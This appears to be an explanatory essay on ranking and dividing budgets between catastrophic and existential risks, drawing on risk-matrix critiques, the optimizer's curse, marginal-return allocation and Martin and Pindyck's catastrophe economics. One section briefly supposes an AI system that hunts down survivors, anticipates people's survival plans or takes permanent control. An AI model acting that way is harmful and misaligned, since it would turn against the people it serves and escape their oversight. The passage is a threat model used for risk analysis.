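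The World Economic Forum says respondents estimated the "likely impact" of each risk. Respondents therefore had to decide for themselves whether to give a disaster a lower score because it was improbable, and two people who agreed that nuclear war is unlikely but devastating could have scored it very differently. A seven-point scale also cannot show that one disaster would be a thousand times worse than another. The closest the survey comes to a total is a separate question about the general outlook, but its results are shares of respondents, not probabilities. The gloomiest answer, "global catastrophic risks looming", was chosen by 8% of respondents for the next two years and 19% for the next ten.

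RAND wrote its assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which needed it to meet a legal requirement. It covers six hazards that could set back or end human civilisation: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The UK method leaves out events this extreme. RAND found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It does not rank all six hazards, because it estimates likelihoods only where it considers that feasible.

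### Smaller risks above larger ones

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, with the UK's likelihood bands and an invented impact band for disasters that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, a 6% chance of killing 1,100 people ranks above a 4.5% chance of killing 9,000. Both dangers get the same impact score, but the first gets a 4 for likelihood and the second a 3. But on average, the first would kill 66 people and the second 405.

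Very different risks can also end up in the same cell, which Cox calls range compression. If Ord's estimates are spread evenly over the century, the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next five years is about 0.5% from AI, 0.005% from nuclear war and 0.000005% from asteroids and comets. On the UK scale, AI would score 2 for likelihood. Nuclear war and asteroids would both score 1 for likelihood and get the top score for impact, although Ord thinks an existential catastrophe is a thousand times as likely from nuclear war. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

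The errors are worst when the most severe dangers are also the least likely. A simple grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 counted as high and those below it as low. A danger with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is high on one scale and low on the other, so it counts as medium. A danger with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so it counts as low. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.09 for the first danger and 0.14 for the second, so the grid ranks the smaller risk higher.

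In both cases, the likelihood and the severity add up to 0.75. If that were true of every danger on the grid, every "medium" danger would be smaller than every "low" one, and a person who chose at random would do better than one who followed the ratings. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such conditions. Real risks never fit this pattern exactly, but in a list that runs from frequent floods to a very rare global catastrophe, the more severe risks also tend to be less likely.

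Scoring systems with more than two factors have the same weakness. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, repeats an example from earlier work by Cox and two colleagues, in which analysts score two biological agents from 1 to 6 for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. A score of 3 or 4 counts as medium, and 5 or 6 as high. An agent that scores 3, 3 and 6 is medium, medium and high, so it ranks above one that scores 4 on everything. If the danger depends on the three scores multiplied together, however, the first agent comes to 54 and the second to 64, and the order reverses. (Rozell prints 36 for the first product, a slip that does not affect the point.)

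Rozell prefers a very simple numerical estimate or, failing that, openly subjective expert judgement, which at least doesn't hide guesswork behind a method that looks objective.

### When measures overlap

Even a perfect list of risks leaves open which measures to take. The obvious next step is to score each possible measure by how much risk it would remove and fund the measures from the highest score down until the money runs out.

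Suppose there is enough money to pay for two of three measures. A and B would each remove the same five percentage points of risk, and C would remove a different three. For example, A and B might be two ways of stopping the same terrorists from buying dangerous DNA, and C a stockpile of masks for an unrelated outbreak. Funding from the top of the ranking would mean choosing A and B, which together remove only five points, because B would remove no risk that A doesn't already remove. A and C would remove eight. Each score is correct for a measure funded alone, but B's five points fall to zero when A is also funded, and a single score can't show both values.

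When nobody knows whether measures will work, they can be linked in a less visible way, because the success of one may make the success of another more or less likely. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that when uncertain benefits are correlated like this, the common advice to rank measures and fund them from the top conflicts with the equally common advice to choose the set with the greatest total benefit.

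Suppose a funder can choose two of three measures against a 10% danger, and any one that works would remove the danger completely. A and B each have a 60% chance of working, but they rest on the same untested theory, so they will succeed or fail together. C rests on an unrelated theory and has a 40% chance. Scored separately, the measures remove 6, 6 and 4 percentage points on average. Funding A and B together still removes only 6 points, because B works only when A does. Funding A and C removes 7.6, because there is a 76% chance that at least one of them works. C has the lowest score but belongs in the best pair because it can work even if the theory behind A and B is wrong.

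According to Cox, the priority scores used in homeland security, environmental protection and business generally do not account for such correlations. He recommends the methods investors use to build a portfolio, which compare whole sets of measures.

A simpler fix is to score the remaining measures again after each choice. Once the funder has paid for A, B's score drops to zero in both examples and C moves ahead of it. But rescoring doesn't help with measures that work only in combination. If an early-warning system for pandemics and spare vaccine factories were each useless without the other, both would score zero every time, and a funder who always chose the best next measure would never start on either.

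Ranking is not always wrong, however. Keisler and Linkov (2011) explain in *Managing a portfolio of risks* that if measures interact only by competing for the same money, a funder can rank them by value per unit of cost and pay for them in that order. They recommend coordinated management when a decision or event concerning one risk could change the best decision about another. This takes more work, because someone has to estimate how the measures in each possible set affect one another, and twenty measures form more than a million sets. Keisler and Linkov accept that going through the possibilities one by one may be impractical when there are many interactions.

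### Why the top estimate tends to be too high

The risk at the top of a list may be there partly because somebody overestimated it. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* defines the curse as the tendency of anyone who picks the best of several uncertain options to overestimate the one they pick. In its example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages about 0.85, because the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upward.

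The blogger titotal (2026) applied the idea to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulating a researcher who assesses 100 possible threats. Each threat's true probability of destroying humanity is at least 1 in 10 million, and higher probabilities are increasingly rare, with a tenth of threats above 1 in a million and a hundredth above 1 in 100,000. The researcher misjudges each probability by a random factor, which is less than 100 in either direction about two-thirds of the time. Across thousands of runs, the top-ranked threat typically appeared to have about a 1 in 100 chance of destroying humanity, but its true probability was closer to 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

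Most of that factor comes from the assumed errors. Nine-tenths of the true risks lie within a factor of ten of one another, while the errors span many orders of magnitude, so the top-ranked threat is usually one with an exceptionally large error. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 80,000-fold, close to the simulation's result. With ten threats instead of 100, titotal got an overestimate of about 1,000-fold. If errors were typically threefold, the margin Ord gave for his own figures, the largest of eleven would be only about fivefold. titotal based the larger errors on how widely forecasters disagree, but acknowledges that disagreement is not the same as error.

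The model's results also depend on the true risks it assumes, with only about one threat in 100,000 having a probability above 1%. Anyone who accepts that assumption has nearly ruled out a 10% risk from AI before hearing any argument about AI. titotal chose this distribution because it roughly fits the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, but concedes that a pattern among events of one kind may not hold across different kinds of threat.

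The median also fails to reflect the few threats that look serious and really are, which matter for decisions. Under the model's own assumptions, a threat that the researcher puts at 1% has a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million, but those few threats raise the average to about 1 in 85,000. Someone who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average should use the second figure, which makes the 1% estimate about 850 times too high. That is still a huge error, but its size depends heavily on whether it is measured against the median or the average.

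In a second simulation, titotal divided the threats into a well-studied half, with errors usually below tenfold, and a speculative half, with errors usually below a hundredfold. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, although the well-studied one was actually four times as dangerous. Correcting the estimates doesn't change their order if all are equally uncertain, so the top-ranked threat is still the best guess for the most dangerous one, but it can reverse the order if some are much more uncertain than others.

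That matters for Ord's table, which puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, a smaller gap than the factor of 175 in the simulation. titotal suggests that if Ord also considered the AI estimate much more uncertain, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger. But the size of the correction depends on how large the errors are, which nobody can measure.

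Some estimators may already allow for the curse. titotal points out that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, cut its estimate of the benefits of treating children for worms by a factor of about eight because the evidence relied heavily on a single trial. titotal found no such explicit adjustment for existential risks, though cautious people may make one informally. The model also ranks a different risk first in almost every run, whereas AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war keep appearing on real lists. titotal, like Aird, attributes this agreement to estimators influencing one another, but the lists would also agree if these three risks really were the largest.

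An error in the top entry affects the total as well as the ranking. If Ord's 10% for AI should be 1% and his other figures are right, the total falls from 17.8% to 9.6%.

### Why people still make rankings

Rankings are easy to produce. The World Economic Forum can score 33 risks with one questionnaire, while properly analysing a portfolio of risks requires estimating every important interaction between them. Public rankings also let people outside government check the reasoning and prepare. The UK Government publishes its risk register mainly for businesses, charities and others who plan for emergencies, although it leaves out some highly sensitive subjects.

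Lists can also reveal neglected hazards, because someone has to review them regularly and ask what is missing. The 2026 UK register has new entries for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, disruption to data centres and networks, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. Officials also raised the impact score for a water supply failure to catastrophic, after further analysis showed it would harm essential services much more than they had expected. The World Economic Forum lets respondents name risks that its list leaves out.

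The people who compile these lists do consider interactions. The UK register includes eight linked scenarios, and the World Economic Forum asks respondents which risks each risk is likely to trigger. Someone who reads only the sorted list misses this information. Some preparation doesn't depend on the order. The UK Government says the country maintains stockpiles and emergency teams for the consequences that many disasters share.

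Rozell accepts that broad ranks can work when too little is known for anything more precise, as is the case with many existential risks. But the categories still have to cover the right range of probabilities. Each of the UK's middle likelihood bands covers a factor of five, and if officials continued the scale below 0.2% in the same steps, Ord's figures for nuclear war and asteroids would fall into different bands. Officials would also have to include the highly unlikely extremes they now leave out, since nearly all existential risks are among them.

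## How should a limited budget be divided between the risks?

Instead of working down a ranking, a funder can use a rule from economics and divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each risk reduces total risk by the same amount. Suppose the last million dollars spent on AI risk lowered total risk by 0.002 percentage points, and another million spent on preventing nuclear war would lower it by 0.003. Moving a million from AI to nuclear war would lower total risk by a further 0.001 points without increasing the budget. Each further move would usually gain less, because the added nuclear money would go to less effective projects and the AI cuts would fall on more effective ones. The funder stops when moving money would no longer lower total risk.

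The rule depends on the marginal return, which can differ greatly from the average return. Asteroid surveys were probably good value, but astronomers have already found nearly all the largest asteroids near the Earth, so another dollar for the same search would achieve little. Under this rule, a risk gets nothing if the first dollar spent on it would achieve less than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

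### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe how much existential risk the next dollar removes, so many people in the effective altruism movement estimate it from a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which credits the framework to the funder Coefficient Giving, defines these terms in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve. Neglectedness is higher when less is being spent now, because an extra dollar is then a larger percentage increase. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

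Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $200 million a year on a 10% risk, and that doubling this would remove a hundredth of the risk. The extra $200 million would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.0005 points per million dollars. Suppose the world also spends $10 million a year on a 0.1% risk, and that doubling this would remove a tenth of it. The extra $10 million would reduce that risk by 0.01 points, or 0.001 points per million dollars. The second risk is a hundred times smaller, but it is ten times as tractable and twenty times as neglected, so the next dollar spent on it does twice as much good.

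The multiplication is exact, but it is easy to put inconsistent numbers into it. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post on rough calculations of this kind, describes the mistake of defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when counting the money spent on it. Someone might count the danger from all pandemics but only the spending on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make pandemics look far more neglected than they are. 80,000 Hours adds that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore make a risk look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundaries.

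The result also applies only to small additions to current spending. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the formula holds for any relation between spending and results, so on its own it can't predict how later dollars will perform. To divide a whole budget, a funder needs to know how quickly returns fall as spending grows.

### Why the shape of returns matters

This example divides a budget between only AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, using Ord's estimates of 10%, 3.3% and 0.1%. It assumes that the risks are equally tractable, meaning that the same spending removes the same fraction of each. It also adds the risks instead of multiplying the survival chances, because the difference is small.

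With constant returns, every dollar spent on a risk removes the same amount of it as the one before. A dollar for AI then removes three times as much risk as a dollar for pandemics and a hundred times as much as a dollar for nuclear war, so the whole budget goes to AI until there is no AI risk left to remove. This plan is very sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If a dollar for AI were only 1% better than a dollar for pandemics, AI would still get the whole budget, and a tiny correction to either estimate would move all of it to pandemics.

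With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the spending on a risk removes the same number of percentage points. If x is the amount spent and k measures how well the risk responds, the reduction is k ln x plus a constant, and the next dollar removes

k/x

The last dollar spent on each risk has the same effect when k/x is the same for every risk, so each risk's share of the budget should be proportional to its k. If k is proportional to the size of the risk, AI gets 10/13.43 of the money, or 74%, engineered pandemics get 25%, and nuclear war gets 0.7%. If nuclear work is ten times as tractable as work on the other two risks, its k rises from 0.1 to 1, and the shares become 70% for AI, 23% for pandemics and 7% for nuclear war.

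Even with diminishing returns, some risks may get no money. Under the formula k/x, even a tiny risk gets something because the first dollar is infinitely valuable. *The Water Puzzle and Marginal Utility Optimization* (2024), a mathematical paper on dividing one budget among several projects, uses a formula that limits the first dollar's value. Under that formula, as applied here, spending the whole budget on one risk would halve it, and spending twice the budget would remove two-thirds of it. AI then gets 90% of the budget and pandemics get 10%. Nuclear war gets nothing, and would get its first dollar only if the budget were almost fourteen times larger.

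The table adds square-root returns, where spending four times as much removes twice as much risk.

| Returns to spending | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Nuclear war, if ten times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Limited first-dollar value | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Logarithmic | 74% | 25% | 0.7% | 7% |

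Two funders who agree on every probability in Ord's table could still disagree about whether to fund nuclear work at all, because they expect returns to diminish at different rates.

The shape of returns also determines how much funding an old risk loses when a new one appears. Suppose the funder had never heard of AI risk. With logarithmic returns, nuclear war would get 2.9% of the budget and pandemics the rest. Adding AI would cut the nuclear share to 0.7%, a loss of about three-quarters, although nuclear war would be as dangerous as before. If the budget grew about fourfold at the same time, nuclear work would keep the same amount of money. With constant returns, an old risk that had been the best option would lose all its funding to a new risk that was a better option, however much the budget grew, until the new risk was eliminated.

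### Are returns really logarithmic?

The main theoretical case for logarithmic returns comes from a series of posts Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considers a field of many separate problems, some of which take $1,000 of work to solve, some $10,000, some $100,000 and so on, with about as many at each level. The harder problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. If people start with the easiest, clearing each level costs ten times as much as clearing the last and brings roughly the same benefit, so returns are roughly logarithmic. He found a similar pattern when people know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, though returns then fall a little more slowly.

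Other fields offer some evidence that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt notes that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. This fits logarithmic returns, though he says there may be other explanations. He expects the pattern not to hold at the start and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature research fields but square-root returns in young ones. The study measured progress indirectly, by how the number of first-rate contributors grew with the total number of contributors. Work on AI risk is young, and if square-root returns fit it better, more of the money should go to the largest risks.

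Some problems have a structure that people already understand. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a garden, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount. Stockpiling masks may be similar. A commenter on the post describes logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, as "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption for people who know nothing specific about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced and distributed one, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Another commenter looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation to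 fund, so there was no way to spend the first dollar, which logarithmic returns would make extremely valuable.

The post's main argument is that tractability varies less than people think. Suppose doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance, and the post argues that humanity could do better than that on most solvable problems. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a hundredfold range of tractability.

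If the post is right, tractability could cancel the hundredfold gap between Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war only with nuclear war at the top of the tractability range and AI at the bottom. Neglectedness could still reverse the order, as in the invented example above. However, the post excludes problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, and some researchers think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of them.

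### Ord's principle of proportionality

In *The Precipice*, Ord says that if risks are equally tractable, or if we have no idea which are more tractable, the ideal global portfolio gives each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. Applied to his full table of risk estimates, this would give about 53% of resources to AI, 18% to engineered pandemics, 0.5% to nuclear war, and 28% to unforeseen and other human-made risks together. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that broader work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, may be among the best ways to address these last two categories.

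With logarithmic returns, the principle follows directly from the k/x formula. It also holds when nothing is known about tractability, because only the average value of k matters, and someone with no information would expect the same average for every risk. But equal tractability alone does not imply the principle. With constant returns, the ideal portfolio for equally tractable risks puts the whole budget on the largest risk, and with square-root returns it divides the budget in proportion to the squares of the risks.

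Ord credits the point to Cotton-Barratt, probably referring to a passage in the same series of posts. There, Cotton-Barratt considers someone who knows the benefit of solving each problem but not the difficulty. He conjectures that the best approach is to work on all the problems at once, dividing resources in proportion to the benefits. He gives no proof and writes that he "didn't see an easy way of doing analysis on it".

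The four critics of Ord's table noticed this gap, but they mainly object that the principle puts ignorance in place of evidence on tractability. They accept that Ord may have had good reasons for saying so little about tractability, since it is very hard to estimate, but think he should have explained them. They do approve of working out the ideal portfolio before considering who currently funds what.

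They suspect that biological risk is more tractable than AI risk, which could change the division of the budget considerably. If work on engineered pandemics were three times as tractable as work on AI, then with three risks and logarithmic returns, pandemics and AI would each get almost exactly half the money. A funder who finds the evidence for that difference weak could make a smaller adjustment, but has little reason to make none if the evidence points in one direction.

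### One donor or the whole world

The ideal division of the world's spending between the risks is a poor guide to how a single donor should split a gift. Ord advises individuals and groups to help bring the world's spending closer to that ideal, which often means giving everything to one risk.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world spends $800 million a year on AI risk, $196 million on engineered pandemics and $4 million on nuclear war. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the ideal division of the same total is about $744 million for AI, $248 million for pandemics and $7.4 million for nuclear war. The next dollar spent on preventing nuclear war therefore does about twice as much good as the next dollar spent on AI risk, and about one and a half times as much as the next dollar spent on pandemics. A donor with $1 million would do the most good by giving all of it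 to nuclear work, even though nuclear war is by far the smallest of the three risks and its ideal share of the budget is less than 1%.

That advice holds for about the first $1.9 million, after which work on pandemics becomes an equally good use of money. If ten donors each made the same calculation and gave $1 million without telling one another, they would exceed that amount, and the last of them would have done more good by funding work on pandemics or AI.

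Workers are less interchangeable than dollars. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* advises people to look for areas where an extra year of work will have the greatest impact, and the organisation also asks them to consider their fit for the work. According to its longer article on the framework, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. In the example above, someone who would be three times as productive in AI research as in arms control should choose AI, even though the average nuclear worker would achieve twice as much as the average AI worker. Fit is one reason an expert in an old risk shouldn't necessarily move when a larger one appears.

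### Measures that act on several risks

The rule of equal marginal returns works better when a funder applies it to measures rather than to risks, because one measure can protect against several risks. For example, a store of food could help people survive a nuclear winter, an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, and its value is the sum of its benefits against all of them.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. If c, g and e are the probabilities that a danger gets through each layer, given that it got through the ones before, the probability of extinction is

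p = c × g × e

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which then has a 50% chance of becoming global, and a global catastrophe has a 2% chance of causing extinction. The risk of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any of the three probabilities halves that risk, so a funder should look for the probability that a given amount of money would cut by the largest proportion. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, removes a tenth of the risk, while lowering the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction by one point, from 2% to 1%, removes half of it.

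A probability close to 100% can be very hard to halve. A large asteroid, for example, does global damage as soon as it hits, so there is little point in paying for a response to the impact, and the money should go towards deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all of them if the budget is large enough. As the best opportunities in one layer run out, another layer, or another risk, comes to offer equally good value. They don't work out how to divide money between different risks, though they note that someone could extend the formula to do so.

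Broad measures can achieve a lot even if they reduce each risk only slightly. Ord's estimate of the total risk is about 17%, so a 1% relative cut would lower it by 0.17 percentage points, more than eliminating the entire 0.1% risk from nuclear war. A hazard-by-hazard ranking doesn't show this because it divides the reduction among eleven rows. In the nuclear row, a 1% cut lowers the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, so someone choosing between nuclear projects would probably pass over the broad measure.

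*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) offers some evidence from ordinary emergency planning. Its model chooses homeland-security projects to minimise the expected harm from many hazards within a budget. At different budget levels, the model often chose highly effective projects, especially those that reduce several hazards. Larger budgets brought diminishing returns.

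Finding measures that help against every risk is harder. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places are most resilient to global catastrophes, covers nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions, impacts from space, geomagnetic storms, large cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses. Geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems help against many of these. But some of these advantages conflict, and what protects people from the immediate impact may leave them worse off later. No place is resilient to all of the catastrophes. Australia is resilient to the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation.

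The four critics of Ord's table would first fund resilience up to an acceptable level, and then reduce specific risks. They don't specify that level, but under the rule of equal marginal returns, funding for resilience should stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Some measures may reach that point early. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that building more disaster shelters would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

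### Do broad measures help against AI?

Advanced AI, which that review doesn't cover, is the most serious problem for the case for resilience. Unlike a virus, an AI system trying to kill everyone might look for survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk, and warn that a deliberate attacker could anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. Food stores and remote islands would then be much less useful than in a nuclear winter. They would also do little against an AI that took permanent control without killing anyone.

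If a broad measure cut every risk in Ord's table except AI by 1%, it would gain about 0.09 points instead of 0.17, slightly less than removing the nuclear risk completely. But a nuclear programme is unlikely to achieve that. More realistically, it might cut the nuclear risk by a tenth, which would gain 0.01 points. A broad measure could match that by cutting every risk except AI by just over 0.1%.

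The objection is weaker for measures that act before a catastrophe begins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that bad global governance weakens humanity's defences against many dangers, and *Extinction of the Human Species* argues that a civilisation that deals well with known catastrophes will be better at coordinating against new ones. Governments that could agree on limits for nuclear weapons might also find it easier to agree on limits for AI. There are no good estimates of how much AI risk such improvements would remove. But if they removed only a hundredth of it and did nothing else, total risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, as much as if the nuclear risk were eliminated.

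## Should society avert every catastrophe that is worth averting on its own?

A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between risks, but a whole society can also decide how much to spend. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when projects are large compared with the economy, it can be a mistake to fund every one whose benefits exceed its costs. Averting one catastrophe changes how much it is worth paying to avert the next, even if the two are unrelated.

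They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption that it would permanently give up to remove the danger. That share depends on risk aversion, which measures how much more an extra dollar matters to people when they are poorer. If consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes twice as valuable when risk aversion is 1, four times as valuable when it is 2, and sixteen times as valuable when it is 4. Estimates from studies of financial markets and the wider economy are usually between 2 and 5.

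### Two catastrophes that halve consumption

In the simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption from then on. Consumption is 1 today. At the future date it will be 1 if society averts both catastrophes, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. With risk aversion of 2, the utility of consuming C is −1/C, and welfare is the sum of the utilities at the two dates. (Welfare is always negative on this scale, and the figure closest to zero is the best.)

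If society does nothing, welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If it averts one catastrophe by giving up a share w of consumption at both dates, welfare is −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. Society would therefore give up to 40% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe. By the same method, it would give up to 60% to avert both, and up to 33% to avert one if the other did not exist.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption.

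| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the usual test, because society would pay 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe and doing so costs 35%. Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting only one is best. After society averts the first, the second is the only threat left, and society would pay only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert it, which is less than the cost.

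Each catastrophe is a background risk that affects the value of averting the other in two opposite ways. It leaves people with less to lose, since halving 0.5 destroys half as much as halving 1. But it also makes them poorer, so they need what remains more. The table shows the same calculation for two lower values of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Willingness to pay to avert one, if it is the only threat | Willingness to pay to avert one, if the other remains | Willingness to pay to avert both |
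|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17% | 38% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 60% |

When risk aversion is zero, an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor, so only the first effect operates and background risk lowers willingness to pay. When risk aversion is 1, the two effects cancel. When it is above 1, as most economists think it is, the second effect is stronger, so background risk raises willingness to pay.

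### Benefits add and costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, several types of catastrophe occur at random, each with its own average frequency, and any of them can recur. Each occurrence permanently lowers consumption by a random percentage, and consumption then continues growing from the lower level. Society can eliminate a type of catastrophe by paying a permanent tax on consumption.

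Let η be risk aversion, w the willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe and τ the tax needed to avert it. The benefit B and the cost K, measured in utility, are

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

For risk aversion above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

where the sum and the product include only the catastrophes it averts. Doing nothing scores 1.

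Benefits add because each independent danger contributes its own amount to the expected loss. Costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what the previous ones left, and hurts more because people are already poorer. If society is going to avert the first catastrophe, the second is worth averting only if

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

In one example, society would pay up to 60% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe and up to 20% to avert a second. Averting the second costs 10%, so it is worth doing on its own. But after averting the first, society would pay only 4.3% of its remaining consumption to avert the second, so it should not avert both. With risk aversion of 3, the benefit of averting the second is about 2.4 times the cost, and it would have to be at least 6.25 times the cost to justify averting it as well as the first.

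Taking the projects one at a time, best first, can also go wrong. Suppose risk aversion is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Society would pay up to 50% of consumption to avert the first, and averting it costs 33%. Society would pay up to 37.5% to avert either of the others, and averting each one costs 20%.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
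| First and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

The best plan is to avert the second and third catastrophes and accept the first, even though society should choose the first if it could avert only one. Averting the second and third together costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than averting the first alone, and brings a larger benefit. Averting the first as well would take a third of the remaining consumption. A society that began with the first and kept adding projects as long as each one helped would stop at a score of 1.39 and miss the best plan.

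The effect can occur even when every project is small. Suppose there are many small catastrophes, each of which would cost 1.5% of consumption to avert, and society would be willing to pay 2% to avert any one of them on its own. It should avert about 17 of them if risk aversion is 2, and only 6 if it is 4. If risk aversion is high enough, society should avert just one, however many are worth averting on their own.

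These results also hold when dangers are only reduced, not eliminated. In the full model, a society with risk aversion of 2 that would pay 40% of consumption to eliminate a catastrophe would pay 25% to halve its frequency. That is more than half as much, because the first reductions come while people are still exposed to most of the danger.

### An illustration with seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the formula to seven real dangers. The losses and costs in the table are percentages of consumption, and the loss from a pandemic includes an allowance for deaths.

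| Catastrophe | Events per 100 years | Average loss | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 2 | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
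| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Willingness to pay exceeds the cost in every row, so a society that judged each catastrophe separately would avert all seven. With risk aversion of 2, it should avert only five, leaving out the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With risk aversion of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe, pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe is now included because it is the rarest of the seven but the most severe, and higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses.

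Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are rough and that readers may disagree with them. They got the rate for nuclear terrorism by averaging one estimate of about 50% per decade with others of about 5%. They found no estimates of the cost of preventing pandemics, so they used a best guess. The best set of catastrophes to avert also depends on how much society discounts the future. Across the values they tried, it ranged from all seven catastrophes to the pandemic alone.

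Small changes to the inputs can change which catastrophes society should avert. With risk aversion of 4, society should not avert storms, but that would change if they were about 2% more frequent. The costs of averting nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism both include better surveillance and intelligence, which society might need to pay for only once. If sharing that work cut the extra cost of averting bioterrorism from 3% of consumption to below about 1.9%, society should avert bioterrorism too. The model can account for such overlaps, but the illustration treats the two projects as separate.

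Averting all seven catastrophes would be only slightly worse than averting the best selection of them. With risk aversion of 2, averting the best five is as good as a permanent 28.5% rise in consumption, compared with 27.3% for all seven. With risk aversion of 4, the figures are 51% for the best four and 48% for all seven. Nearly all the benefit comes from averting the largest dangers.

### When catastrophes kill people

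The 2015 model treats every catastrophe as a loss of consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019 working paper, published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021) adds catastrophes that kill people without changing the survivors' consumption. To compare deaths with lost consumption, it uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay to slightly lower their chance of dying, or demand to slightly raise it, as when they take a dangerous job for higher wages. Most estimates are between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and the paper mainly uses 7.

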